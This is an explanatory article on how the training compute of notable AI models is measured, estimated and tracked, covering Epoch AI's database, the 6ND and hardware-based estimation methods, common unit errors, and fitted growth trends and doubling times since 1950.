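# How training compute is distributed across notable AI models, and why some models use far more than others

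## Training compute and the databases that record it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Among models from the last seventy years, the largest figure is more than 10^20 times the smallest. A few models have used ten to a thousand times as much compute as others released around the same time. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that DeepMind built in 2015, is an early example. Forecasters extrapolate training compute, and the European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

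### What the number counts

Training compute is a total number of operations, measured in FLOP, and is easily confused with chip speed, which is measured in FLOP per second and often written FLOPS. Nvidia's V100, a chip that developers were using around 2020, has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second in one common number format. A day at that speed comes to about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, more than the entire training of the original Transformer. That 2017 translation model, whose design most later language models follow, took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, keeps the largest public database of AI models and their training compute.

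Epoch AI counts a fused multiply-add, which a chip carries out as one instruction, as two FLOP. A researcher who counted it as one would report half the figure for the same run, which matters when comparing figures from different sources. For older models that worked in whole numbers, Epoch AI counts integer operations instead. It does not adjust for precision, so a 16-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one.

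A training run turns an untrained model into a working one. The model begins as a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In each step of the run, chips pass a batch of examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the right answer, work backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust the parameters slightly. The original Transformer was trained for 300,000 steps, with 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each batch. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in all the steps.

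Developers now train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. According to Jared Kaplan of the AI company Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as honest and harmless assistants during post-training.

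Epoch AI estimates that pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when European legislators were drafting the AI Act. Reasoning-focused post-training and other newer methods can now also use significant amounts. A pretraining figure is therefore close to the total for a 2021 language model, but a figure for a 2026 model has to include post-training as well to be comparable.

The total usually leaves out the experiments and trial runs that come before the final run, which can reverse a ranking. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 in the final run, but probably more when experiments are included.

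### Reading a logarithmic scale

Charts of training compute almost always use a logarithmic axis because the amounts differ by orders of magnitude, as the models below show. The figure for AlexNet comes from OpenAI, and the one for GPT-6 Astra comes from Our World in Data, a publisher of research data. The others come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
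| AlexNet (image classifier) | 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | 17.7 |
| Transformer (translation) | 2017 | 7 × 10^18 | 18.8 |
| ImageGPT (image generator) | 2020 | 8 × 10^21 | 21.9 |
| Llama 2-70B (language model) | 2023 | 8 × 10^23 | 23.9 |
| Grok 4 (language model) | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 26.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (language model) | 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 27.0 |

On a linear axis of training compute one metre tall, with GPT-6 Astra at the top, Llama 2-70B would sit less than a millimetre above zero, and ImageGPT about a hundredth of a millimetre. All the models from before 2023 would be too close to zero to tell apart.

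On a logarithmic axis, a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude, takes up the same height anywhere on the chart. The Transformer took about 14 times as much compute as AlexNet, so it is about 1.1 orders of magnitude higher. ImageGPT and Llama 2-70B differ by a factor of 100, or two orders of magnitude.

The logarithmic scale also makes large absolute differences look small. GPT-6 Astra used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP more than Grok 4, enough for more than 500 complete Llama 2-70B training runs, but the two models are only 0.3 apart on the chart. When researchers ask whether a model lies far from others of its time, they mean whether the ratio between their training compute is large, regardless of the absolute difference.

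### Why researchers track it

Compute is the easiest input to AI progress to measure. In 2018, OpenAI named algorithms, data and compute as the three factors behind advances in the field and called compute "unusually quantifiable". A better algorithm has no natural unit, and a data set's size does not measure its quality, but the number of operations used in training can at least be compared across an image classifier, a Go program and a chatbot.

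Compute also costs money, so a very large figure means that someone decided to spend a lot. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to its database fields, puts the cost of Llama 2-70B's training compute at about $1.1 million in 2023 dollars. As of September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that training runs above 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of dollars, and that the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions.

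More compute, together with more power and data, has consistently led to better performance, according to the November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*. The link between compute and performance is strong enough that when a developer doesn't disclose a model's compute, Epoch AI sometimes infers it from the model's test scores. The link is strongest within a family of models trained in the same way at different sizes, and weaker between families.

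Some important models used relatively little compute. OpenAI listed the Transformer in an appendix on important results that had needed only modest compute, and estimated that its training run used less than that of ResNet, an image classifier published two years earlier. More recently, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, used no more than 10^26 FLOP, about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. High training compute is some evidence that a model is capable, but compute alone is not enough to rank models by ability.

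### From fifteen systems to a database

The first widely used data set covered 15 systems, from AlexNet to the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published it in 2018 in *AI and Compute*. They chose fairly well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. Such a list can show how fast the biggest runs were growing, but not how much more compute they used than ordinary runs, which it leaves out. OpenAI later added older results going back to 1959, which it aimed to estimate to the right order of magnitude, compared with a factor of two or three for the newer ones.

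Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, compiled 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022, about three times as many as any earlier collection. The larger sample, which included models of ordinary size as well as very large ones, allowed the researchers to see a group of company-built models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, that used two to three orders of magnitude more training compute than the rest.

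That data set became Epoch AI's database, which grew from just over 3,000 models in September 2025 to 3,731 by November 2026. Only 1,429 of the 3,731 have a figure for training compute. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018. It is thin before 2010, with about 215 entries, most of them from textbooks and reviews, so there are few models to compare with an unusual one from 1990.

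### Which models count as notable

Most published analyses use a subset that Epoch AI marks as notable. To enter the database at all, a model needs reliable documentation, some component that learns, and an actual training run; a purely theoretical design does not qualify. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* then sets out six grounds for notability, and any one of them is enough:

- more than 5,000 citations;
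- a high training cost, with the bar at $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is larger;
- use by more than a million people a month;
- state-of-the-art results, which developers usually show on a recognised benchmark (a standard test);
- historical significance equivalent to these;
- notability at least as great as the other grounds require, in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

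To be recognised, a benchmark needs 100 citations, or ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue that treats the benchmark as a key result. Staff can also accept other convincing evidence that a model was the best of its time at a task of real interest. They did so for GraphCast, a weather model whose makers compared it with rivals on a weather database rather than a standalone benchmark.

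Llama 2-70B qualifies as notable on four grounds: its citations (nearly 17,000), its use, its historical significance and its training cost. The cost threshold rises as more expensive models are trained. Once any model has cost more than about $110 million to train, a new model that costs the same as Llama 2-70B no longer qualifies on cost alone.

These rules shape the distribution that researchers study. Models that were expensive to train are included for that reason alone, while cheaper ones must qualify through their citations, users or results. When a developer releases one model in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers the version that used the most compute. Notable models are therefore not a random sample of all trained models, and we can infer little about the typical model of 2024 from the typical notable model of that year.

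Epoch AI's definitions have also changed. The company still lists a threshold of 1,000 citations in the FAQ on the database's main page, but 5,000 in the detailed documentation. A "frontier model" used to be one in the top ten by training compute at the time of its release, and is now one in the top five. Comparing two analyses therefore requires checking which definitions each one used.

Epoch AI's staff gather the entries from literature reviews, conference proceedings, the bibliographies of notable papers, company announcements and suggestions from outsiders. An automated web search looks for new releases every week. Major models usually appear in the database within two weeks, but less prominent ones can take months. Where a developer has published its training compute, staff copy the figure. Otherwise they estimate it and label how far off the estimate might be, from a factor of 3 for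 the best-documented models to about 30 for the most speculative estimates.

### The picture in December 2026

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* charts the subset using data retrieved on 26 November 2026. In a post of 2 December, Our World in Data counted 1,102 notable models, slightly fewer than the 1,128 given in Epoch AI's field guide. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI described the run as its largest ever, with more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. About half of the notable models have no compute figure, and many of those are among the newest leading models, so the chart may be missing larger runs that outsiders have not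 been able to estimate.

Some models on the chart appear to have used far more training compute than others released around the same time. An estimation error could explain such a gap as easily as an enormous budget could, because the most speculative estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30. Even Sevilla and colleagues, who first separated the large-scale models from the others, wrote that they were not confident in the distinction.

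## Estimating the compute of one training run

Developers seldom publish the training compute of their largest models. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Only one figure, for the language model Inflection-2, came directly from the developer's announcement. Epoch AI estimated most of the others from what the developers had disclosed, and it gave no figure for eight models. Anyone making such an estimate first has to decide which computations count toward the model.

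### What belongs to the run

In 2018, OpenAI chose to measure the compute used to train a single model, because it thought this number was the most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Epoch AI likewise defines training compute as the compute used for pretraining plus fine-tuning. Fine-tuning here means any separate phase in which a developer further trains a pretrained model, so it includes the reinforcement learning now used on language models. Both organizations count a multiply-add as two FLOP, regardless of the number format.

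When a developer builds a new version on an older model, the older model's pretraining counts towards the new version's training compute. A version that took a day to fine-tune can therefore have almost the same training compute as the months-long run behind it. Epoch AI's field for training time, however, leaves out the time spent on a previously published base model, so dividing compute by time gives a meaningless speed for such models. About 700 entries in the database have a recorded base model.

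Epoch AI's 2022 guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, leaves out the experiments that come before the final run because reproducing a model takes only the final run, and because developers seldom report the compute used for earlier experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that final runs took less than half of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies that disclosed their figures when they listed on the stock market. Including the rest would more than double the total and would require deciding how to divide shared experiments between models.

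In some projects, the experiments themselves are the result, which raises the question of whether to count all of them. In Neural Architecture Search, for example, a program trained 12,800 candidate networks to find good designs, and OpenAI's 2018 analysis counted them all. Counting only one would give a figure 12,800 times smaller, and this choice could easily determine whether the project looks like an outlier. Programs that learn a game by playing against themselves raise a similar question.

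It is harder to decide whether to count failed runs. If a chip breaks down and the developer restarts from a saved copy of the model, the repeated work uses extra chip time but adds nothing to the finished model. Epoch AI prefers a measure of chip efficiency that excludes this work, though outsiders often can't tell how much work was repeated.

Developers also use one model to produce training data for another. This is called distillation when the new model learns from a stronger model's output. Epoch AI lists distillation and synthetic data among the methods that can now take significant compute. Its accounting rule covers pretrained models that become components of the new one, and a model that only generates training data is not a component. For example, the language model DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from DeepSeek-AI's R1 models, but the table of training costs in the company's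 *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has no entry for training R1. The table also excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments.

The rules for what to count can depend on the purpose of the estimate. For regulation, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only the large pretraining run, even though fine-tuning can make a model significantly more capable. Two figures for the same model can therefore differ and both be correct.

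### Counting operations

For a language model, the usual estimate needs two numbers:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens that the model processes during training.

The 6 comes from the arithmetic for each token. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, the chip multiplies each active parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how the error would change if each network layer's parameters changed, and how it would change if the layer's inputs changed. The preceding layer needs the second result for its own calculation. Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter.

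Adjusting the parameters also takes some arithmetic, but developers do it so rarely that it barely affects the estimate. Meta adjusted Llama 2-70B's parameters only once for every 4 million tokens.

OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, all of them active. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports 3.14 × 10^23 operations from the same calculation with a slightly more exact parameter count. The formula omits the arithmetic for comparing tokens in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in a text, because that arithmetic depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. In GPT-3 it came to less than 10% of the total.

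For newer models, the formula's error can be somewhat larger. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) give a fuller count of the FLOP per token for four models on 4,096-token texts. The table compares their figures with 6 × N.

| Model | Active parameters | 6 × N (billion FLOP per token) | Fuller count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 126 | 155 | +23% |
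| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 222 | 250 | +13% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 432 | 394 | −9% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 2,430 | 2,448 | +1% |

An error of 23% is less than a tenth of an order of magnitude, too small to see on most charts of training compute.

The formula can be further off for small models, because some parameters aren't used in arithmetic. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or piece of a word, and the chip only looks these numbers up. In the original Transformer, embeddings made up about 62 million of the 213 million parameters. Putting all 213 million into the formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, while Epoch AI got 7 × 10^18 by adding up the operations layer by layer.

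Estimates based on parameter count are often too low for image networks. These networks apply the same small set of parameters at many places in a picture, so each parameter accounts for much more than 2 FLOP in a forward pass. Epoch AI recommends counting connections instead of parameters for these models.

D is the number of tokens processed during training, which can differ from the size of the data set. A developer who goes through the data three times processes three times as many tokens as the data set contains. OpenAI, by contrast, trained GPT-3 on only 40% of the documents in its largest collection of web text.

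Reinforcement learning has a different multiplier because the model first generates attempts at a task, known as rollouts, and then trains on them. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes the usual 6. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts 8 × parameters × rollout tokens, and more if a second copy of the model runs alongside as a reference. An outsider can use this formula only if the developer discloses the number of rollout tokens.

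Leaving out reinforcement learning can make a compute estimate much too low. Shen and colleagues trained small models to solve chess puzzles and studied how best to divide a given compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Small chess models differ greatly from leading language models, but counting only pretraining would have missed nearly a third of the compute in the larger runs.

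### Counting hardware

The second method starts from the chips:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time in seconds

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second that a chip can do in theory, and utilisation is the share of it that the training run achieves. An estimate takes four steps:

1. Find the total chip-time. Developers may report it directly, or give the number of chips and the length of the run.
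2. Find the type of chip and the number format that the developer used.
3. Look up the chip's peak speed in that format.
4. Find or assume the utilisation, then multiply.

Epoch AI's estimate for ImageGPT shows how much can rest on assumptions. OpenAI wrote that training the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one V100 chip for 2,500 days. It didn't state the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, since a large company trained the model in 2020, and took the V100's peak speed in that format, 125 trillion FLOP per second. It also assumed a utilisation of 30%:

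2,500 × 86,400 seconds × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A wrong guess about the number format can distort the estimate more than a wrong guess about utilisation. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, reports a week of training on one V100 but not the format or whether the training used the chip's specialised matrix units. Epoch AI judged that these missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

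Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. For large training runs spread over many chips, Epoch AI considers 30 to 50% of peak speed typical. Earlier examples in its 2022 guide range from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google language model. Developers rarely disclose this percentage, and only 63 of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's database have the kind of figure Epoch AI prefers.

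Model FLOP utilisation, the preferred measure, counts only the operations that contribute to the finished model. Hardware FLOP utilisation counts all the operations the chips performed, including repeated or discarded work, so using it in the formula gives a higher total for the same run.

Reinforcement learning complicates the hardware method too. Zhao and colleagues explain that the speed of text generation depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, so its arithmetic units may sit idle much of the time. An estimator who assumed 40% utilisation for a run with many rollouts could easily overstate the run's compute.

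### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

Both methods can be applied to DeepSeek-V3 because DeepSeek-AI published the necessary figures. The model is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and send each token through eight of them, as well as through one additional expert that processes every token. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips.

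Counting operations gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The chip-hours equal 9.59 × 10^9 chip-seconds. Dividing the FLOP by the chip-seconds gives an average of 343 trillion FLOP per second per chip.

To turn this speed into a utilisation, we have to choose which peak speed to compare it with. The H800's peak is about 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, which gives a utilisation of 35%. But DeepSeek-AI did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, and using that peak gives 17%.

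The choice of peak matters when the estimator knows the chip-hours but not the number of tokens. Assuming 40% of the 16-bit peak would give 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, only 15% above the count of operations. Assuming 40% of the 8-bit peak would give 7.6 × 10^24, more than twice the count. The typical range of 30 to 50% is therefore a poor guide for a run with 8-bit numbers, unless the estimator applies it to the 16-bit peak.

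Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, put the utilisation at 38.9% of the 16-bit peak, a little higher than the 35% above. They include the attention arithmetic that the formula leaves out, which brings the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. They also give a figure of 43.7%, which counts attention between every pair of tokens in a text and would bring the total to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. About half of those pairs are unnecessary, because a language model only needs to relate each token to earlier ones. The highest of the three totals, including the formula's, is about a quarter above the lowest, and they differ only in how they count attention.

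Calculating from the chip-hours with DeepSeek's own utilisation figure of 38.9% also gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. This agreement supports the figures for chip-hours and tokens, but it can't confirm the count of operations, because DeepSeek used that count to calculate the utilisation.

Some of the lost speed is easy to trace. In each 19.9-second training step, chips stood idle for about two seconds while others finished their part. DeepSeek also set aside up to 20 of the processing units on each chip for sending data to other chips.

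These totals cover pretraining only. DeepSeek-AI used another 119,000 chip-hours to teach the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. These two stages made up less than 5% of the total chip-hours, so including them would barely change the model's position on a chart.

### How closely the two methods agree

Researchers have estimated the training compute of several other models using both methods. OpenAI published the first three comparisons in this table, and Epoch AI published the one for Llama 2-70B.

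| Model | Counting operations (FLOP) | Counting hardware (FLOP) | Larger divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 4.7 × 10^17 | 5.0 × 10^17 | 1.1 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 2.6 × 10^19 | 2.1 × 10^19 | 1.2 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2-70B (language) | 8.4 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 1.1 |

In its 2022 guide, Epoch AI compared the methods on a few models with enough published detail and found that the estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7. It recommends counting operations where possible, because hardware utilisation is hard to guess, and using the hardware method as a check. OpenAI warned that a hardware estimate can easily be off by a factor of two.

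An error of a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, can't make an ordinary model look as if it had used ten times as much compute as its peers. But these comparisons only include models whose developers published both the design and the chip-time. Estimates are probably less accurate for models whose developers disclose less.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it collects the scores of models with known training compute and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model being estimated. The final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks. Epoch AI used this method to estimate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude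 3.5 Sonnet.

This is the weakest of the three methods because it assumes the developer is about as efficient as its peers. If better algorithms or data let a developer reach the same score with a third of the compute, the estimate will be three times too high. Epoch AI tried to limit the problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the compute of models it had figures for and inferring it from their scores. On average, the inferred value was off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error among the published examples was for DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The method gave 4.6 × 10^24, an overestimate one would expect for an unusually efficient model. For Qwen2.5-72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing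 it above the 10^25 threshold that Epoch AI was trying to apply.

The average error may be larger than 2.2 for newer models. Epoch AI declined to use the method for OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. Part of their score comes from compute used while answering, so the score is a poor guide to their training compute. Epoch AI also left out Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models whose compute it had inferred. Algorithms had improved by then, so the method would have overstated the model's compute. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models now provides one test of such outside estimates.

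The method also hides outliers, because it assumes that each model used about as much compute as others with similar scores. A model that used ten times as much would look ordinary. Epoch AI advises against using inferred figures to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, since the figures were derived from the scores. The database records the estimation method for each model, so researchers can filter out the inferred figures.

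Epoch AI often combines scores with other hints. It estimated the training compute of Mistral's first Large model by dividing the known training cost by a cloud provider's price for chips. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, comments from Anthropic suggested a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars, which Epoch AI converted to a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

Some estimates are derived from other estimates. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which Epoch AI had estimated at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI raised the figure to 1.0 × 10^25 because the older Inflection-2 had used that much and the new model performed better. An error in the GPT-4 estimate would carry over to any estimate derived from it.

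In Epoch AI's database, the label "confident" means a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way, "likely" means a factor of 10, and "speculative" means a factor of 31. Epoch AI still counts an estimate as confident if only the utilisation is a guess, because utilisation typically falls within a narrow range. Not knowing the number format, as with MedBERT, can lower the label to likely. Speculative estimates depend almost entirely on plausible ranges for inputs such as the number of chips and the length of the run. The label describes whichever of compute, parameters and data set size is least certain, which is usually compute.

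### Common slips

Some errors are much larger than any of these ranges and come from simple mistakes with units or inputs.

- Multiply-adds are easy to mistake for FLOP, because labels can mislead. OpenAI's calculation for AlexNet lists 0.75 "GFLOPS" per image and then multiplies by two, because the figure really counts multiply-adds. Some software tools for measuring a model's operations also count a multiply-add as one FLOP.
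- A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them. Mistaking the unit for a petaFLOP, which is just 10^15 operations, makes the result 86,400 times too small. Epoch AI's 2022 guide rounds the unit up to 10^20, which adds 16%. Researchers still use it, for example in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026).
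- Developers sometimes report chip-hours for a whole family of models. Meta gave 3.3 million hours for Llama 2, of which the 70-billion-parameter version took 1.7 million.
- Chip makers may advertise a higher peak speed that applies only when many of the numbers in a calculation are zero. Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 marks these speeds with an asterisk, and they don't apply to ordinary training.
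- A misplaced comma or decimal point can be worth a factor of a thousand. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which tests AI-written research reports, includes a statement that DeepSeek-V3 took "2,788M" chip-hours. The correct figure is 2.788 million. On the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used, 2,788 million hours would have taken about 155 years.

Using total instead of active parameters for a mixture-of-experts model is especially likely to create a false outlier, because the result is too high by an order of magnitude or more but still looks plausible. *UberWeb* (2026) gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the language model Trinity Large, which has 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10^25, about 31 times too high. For DeepSeek-V3, the same mistake gives 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high. A check against chip-hours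 would catch this second error, because each H800 would have had to run at more than six times its 16-bit peak speed and three times its 8-bit peak.

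## Fitting the trend in training compute since 1950

A training run of 10^23 FLOP would have been extraordinarily large in 2016 but modest for a language model in 2024. To judge whether a model is an outlier, researchers fit a trend line to estimate how much compute models of its date usually used. Published doubling times for training compute since 2012 range from 3.4 months to more than two years. They differ mostly because researchers chose different models and dates, and very little because of errors in the estimates for individual runs.

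### Fitting a line to the logarithms

Training compute grows by multiplication, so researchers fit a straight line to its logarithm, a method called log-linear regression:

log10(C) = a + b × t

C is training compute, t is the release date in years, a sets the height of the line, and b is its slope in orders of magnitude per year. The fitted a and b are the values that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Because the residuals are squared, one model two orders of magnitude off the line counts as much as four models one order of magnitude off.

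Researchers report the slope, b, in three ways: as orders of magnitude per year (b itself), as a yearly growth factor (10^b), or as a doubling time in months (12 × log10(2) / b, or about 3.61 / b).

| Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.15 | 24 months |
| 2.3 times | 0.36 | 10 months |
| 4.3 times | 0.63 | 5.7 months |
| 5 times | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
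| 11.5 times | 1.06 | 3.4 months |

Small differences in the growth rate compound. After ten years, a trend that grows by a factor of 5 a year is 4.5 times as high as one that grows by a factor of 4.3 a year from the same start. Rounding a slope before converting it to a doubling time can also mislead. For the years before 2010, Sevilla and colleagues list a slope of 0.2 and a doubling time of 21.3 months, but 3.61 / 0.2 gives 18 months. Their conclusion also gives 18 months, probably because they used the rounded slope.

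An unusual model's release date affects the slope of the fitted line as much as its compute does. Suppose eleven models came out half a year apart, all exactly on a line that doubles every six months. Multiplying the last model's compute by 100 lowers the fitted doubling time to 4.6 months, while doing the same to the first model raises it to 8.6 months. Changing the middle model instead moves the whole line up a little without changing its slope.

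Studies usually also report R-squared, the share of the variation in log compute that the line accounts for. It would be 1 if every model lay on the line. R-squared tends to be higher for longer periods, because they contain more growth for the line to account for. Sevilla and colleagues got 0.70 for all models from 2010 to 2022 and 0.58 when they started in 2012, although the slope was almost the same.

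### How certain a slope is

Researchers use the bootstrap to find out how much a slope depends on the particular models in the sample. They draw models at random from the data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original, so some models appear several times and others not at all. They fit a line to this sample and repeat the procedure, usually 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the slopes gives the 95% interval.

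Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between a half and two in each round, to allow for estimation errors. That range now looks too narrow, since even estimates Epoch AI labels "confident" can be off by a factor of three. Independent errors largely cancel out across hundreds of models, so a wider range would change the slope less than one might expect. But if the estimates for recent years were all too high or all too low, they would bias the slope.

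The bootstrap can't correct for models missing from the data. If the recent leading models without a compute figure used more compute than those with one, the fitted line is too flat.

### The disputed growth rate, 2018 to 2022

Training compute across the 15 systems in OpenAI's 2018 analysis doubled every 3.4 months. It rose by a factor of 300,000 from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. In the older results that OpenAI added in 2019, compute doubled about every two years before 2012. This roughly matched Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the faster growth would soon stop.

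The growth did slow soon afterwards. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer models to OpenAI's chart. The compute of the largest run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. At one doubling every 3.4 months, compute would have grown by a factor of 2^(31/3.4), or about 550, in the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, but GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

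Lyzhov measured the shortfall from OpenAI's trend line instead of from AlphaGo Zero, and estimated that a run that kept up with the trend in April 2021 would have needed roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. A reader pointed out that Lyzhov had confused chips with boards in the estimate for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. The correction lowered AlphaStar's compute from 2 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^22 FLOP but did not change the conclusion.

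Sevilla and colleagues then fitted their larger collection, after removing a few systems with unusually low compute. They divided the history into three eras.

| Era | Models in the fit | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre Deep Learning Era, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Deep Learning Era, 2010 to 2022 (regular-scale models) | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
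| Large-Scale Era, late 2015 to 2022 (large-scale models) | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

Sevilla and colleagues date the rise of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, to 2010, because researchers were by then training large networks on graphics chips and several deep networks were already highly competitive. Many accounts date it to AlexNet in 2012, but starting then makes almost no difference to the doubling time. A single line fitted from 1952 to 2022 would be a poor baseline because the true path bends upwards. Models from around 2010 would look unusually small, and models from both ends of the period unusually large.

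The estimate for the early period is less certain than those for later periods because it is based on only 19 models over 58 years. Growth rates for single fields can be even less certain. Between 2009 and 2022, training compute doubled every 6.0 months for vision models and every 4.8 months for language models, but the uncertainty interval for the 13 game-playing systems was so wide that it included no growth.

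The Large-Scale Era is the most contested part of this account. Sevilla and colleagues picked its models by eye, then chose a Z-score cutoff that matched their picks. They warned that the slower growth might be noise, although other cutoffs gave similar rates. Their fits also show the large-scale and regular-scale trends converging. From 2016 to 2022, the gap between them shrank from a factor of about 1,300 to a factor of 30, and at the same rates the lines would have met a little over five years later.

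To explain why their result differed from OpenAI's, Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to 31 models from their own dataset, covering the period between AlexNet and AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. They got a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes OpenAI's 3.4. OpenAI's rate therefore described those years reasonably well, even though it did not correctly predict later growth.

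Training compute doubled every 4.5 months across the 62 models from AlphaZero to early 2022. A single line through both periods gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, slower than either period alone, because the first line ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the second starts about 20 times lower, at 5 × 10^19. Without the large-scale models the drop is only a factor of five, so much of it probably comes from the very large systems near the end of the first period. Splitting the data at a peak like this can make a more gradual trend look like two steep ones.

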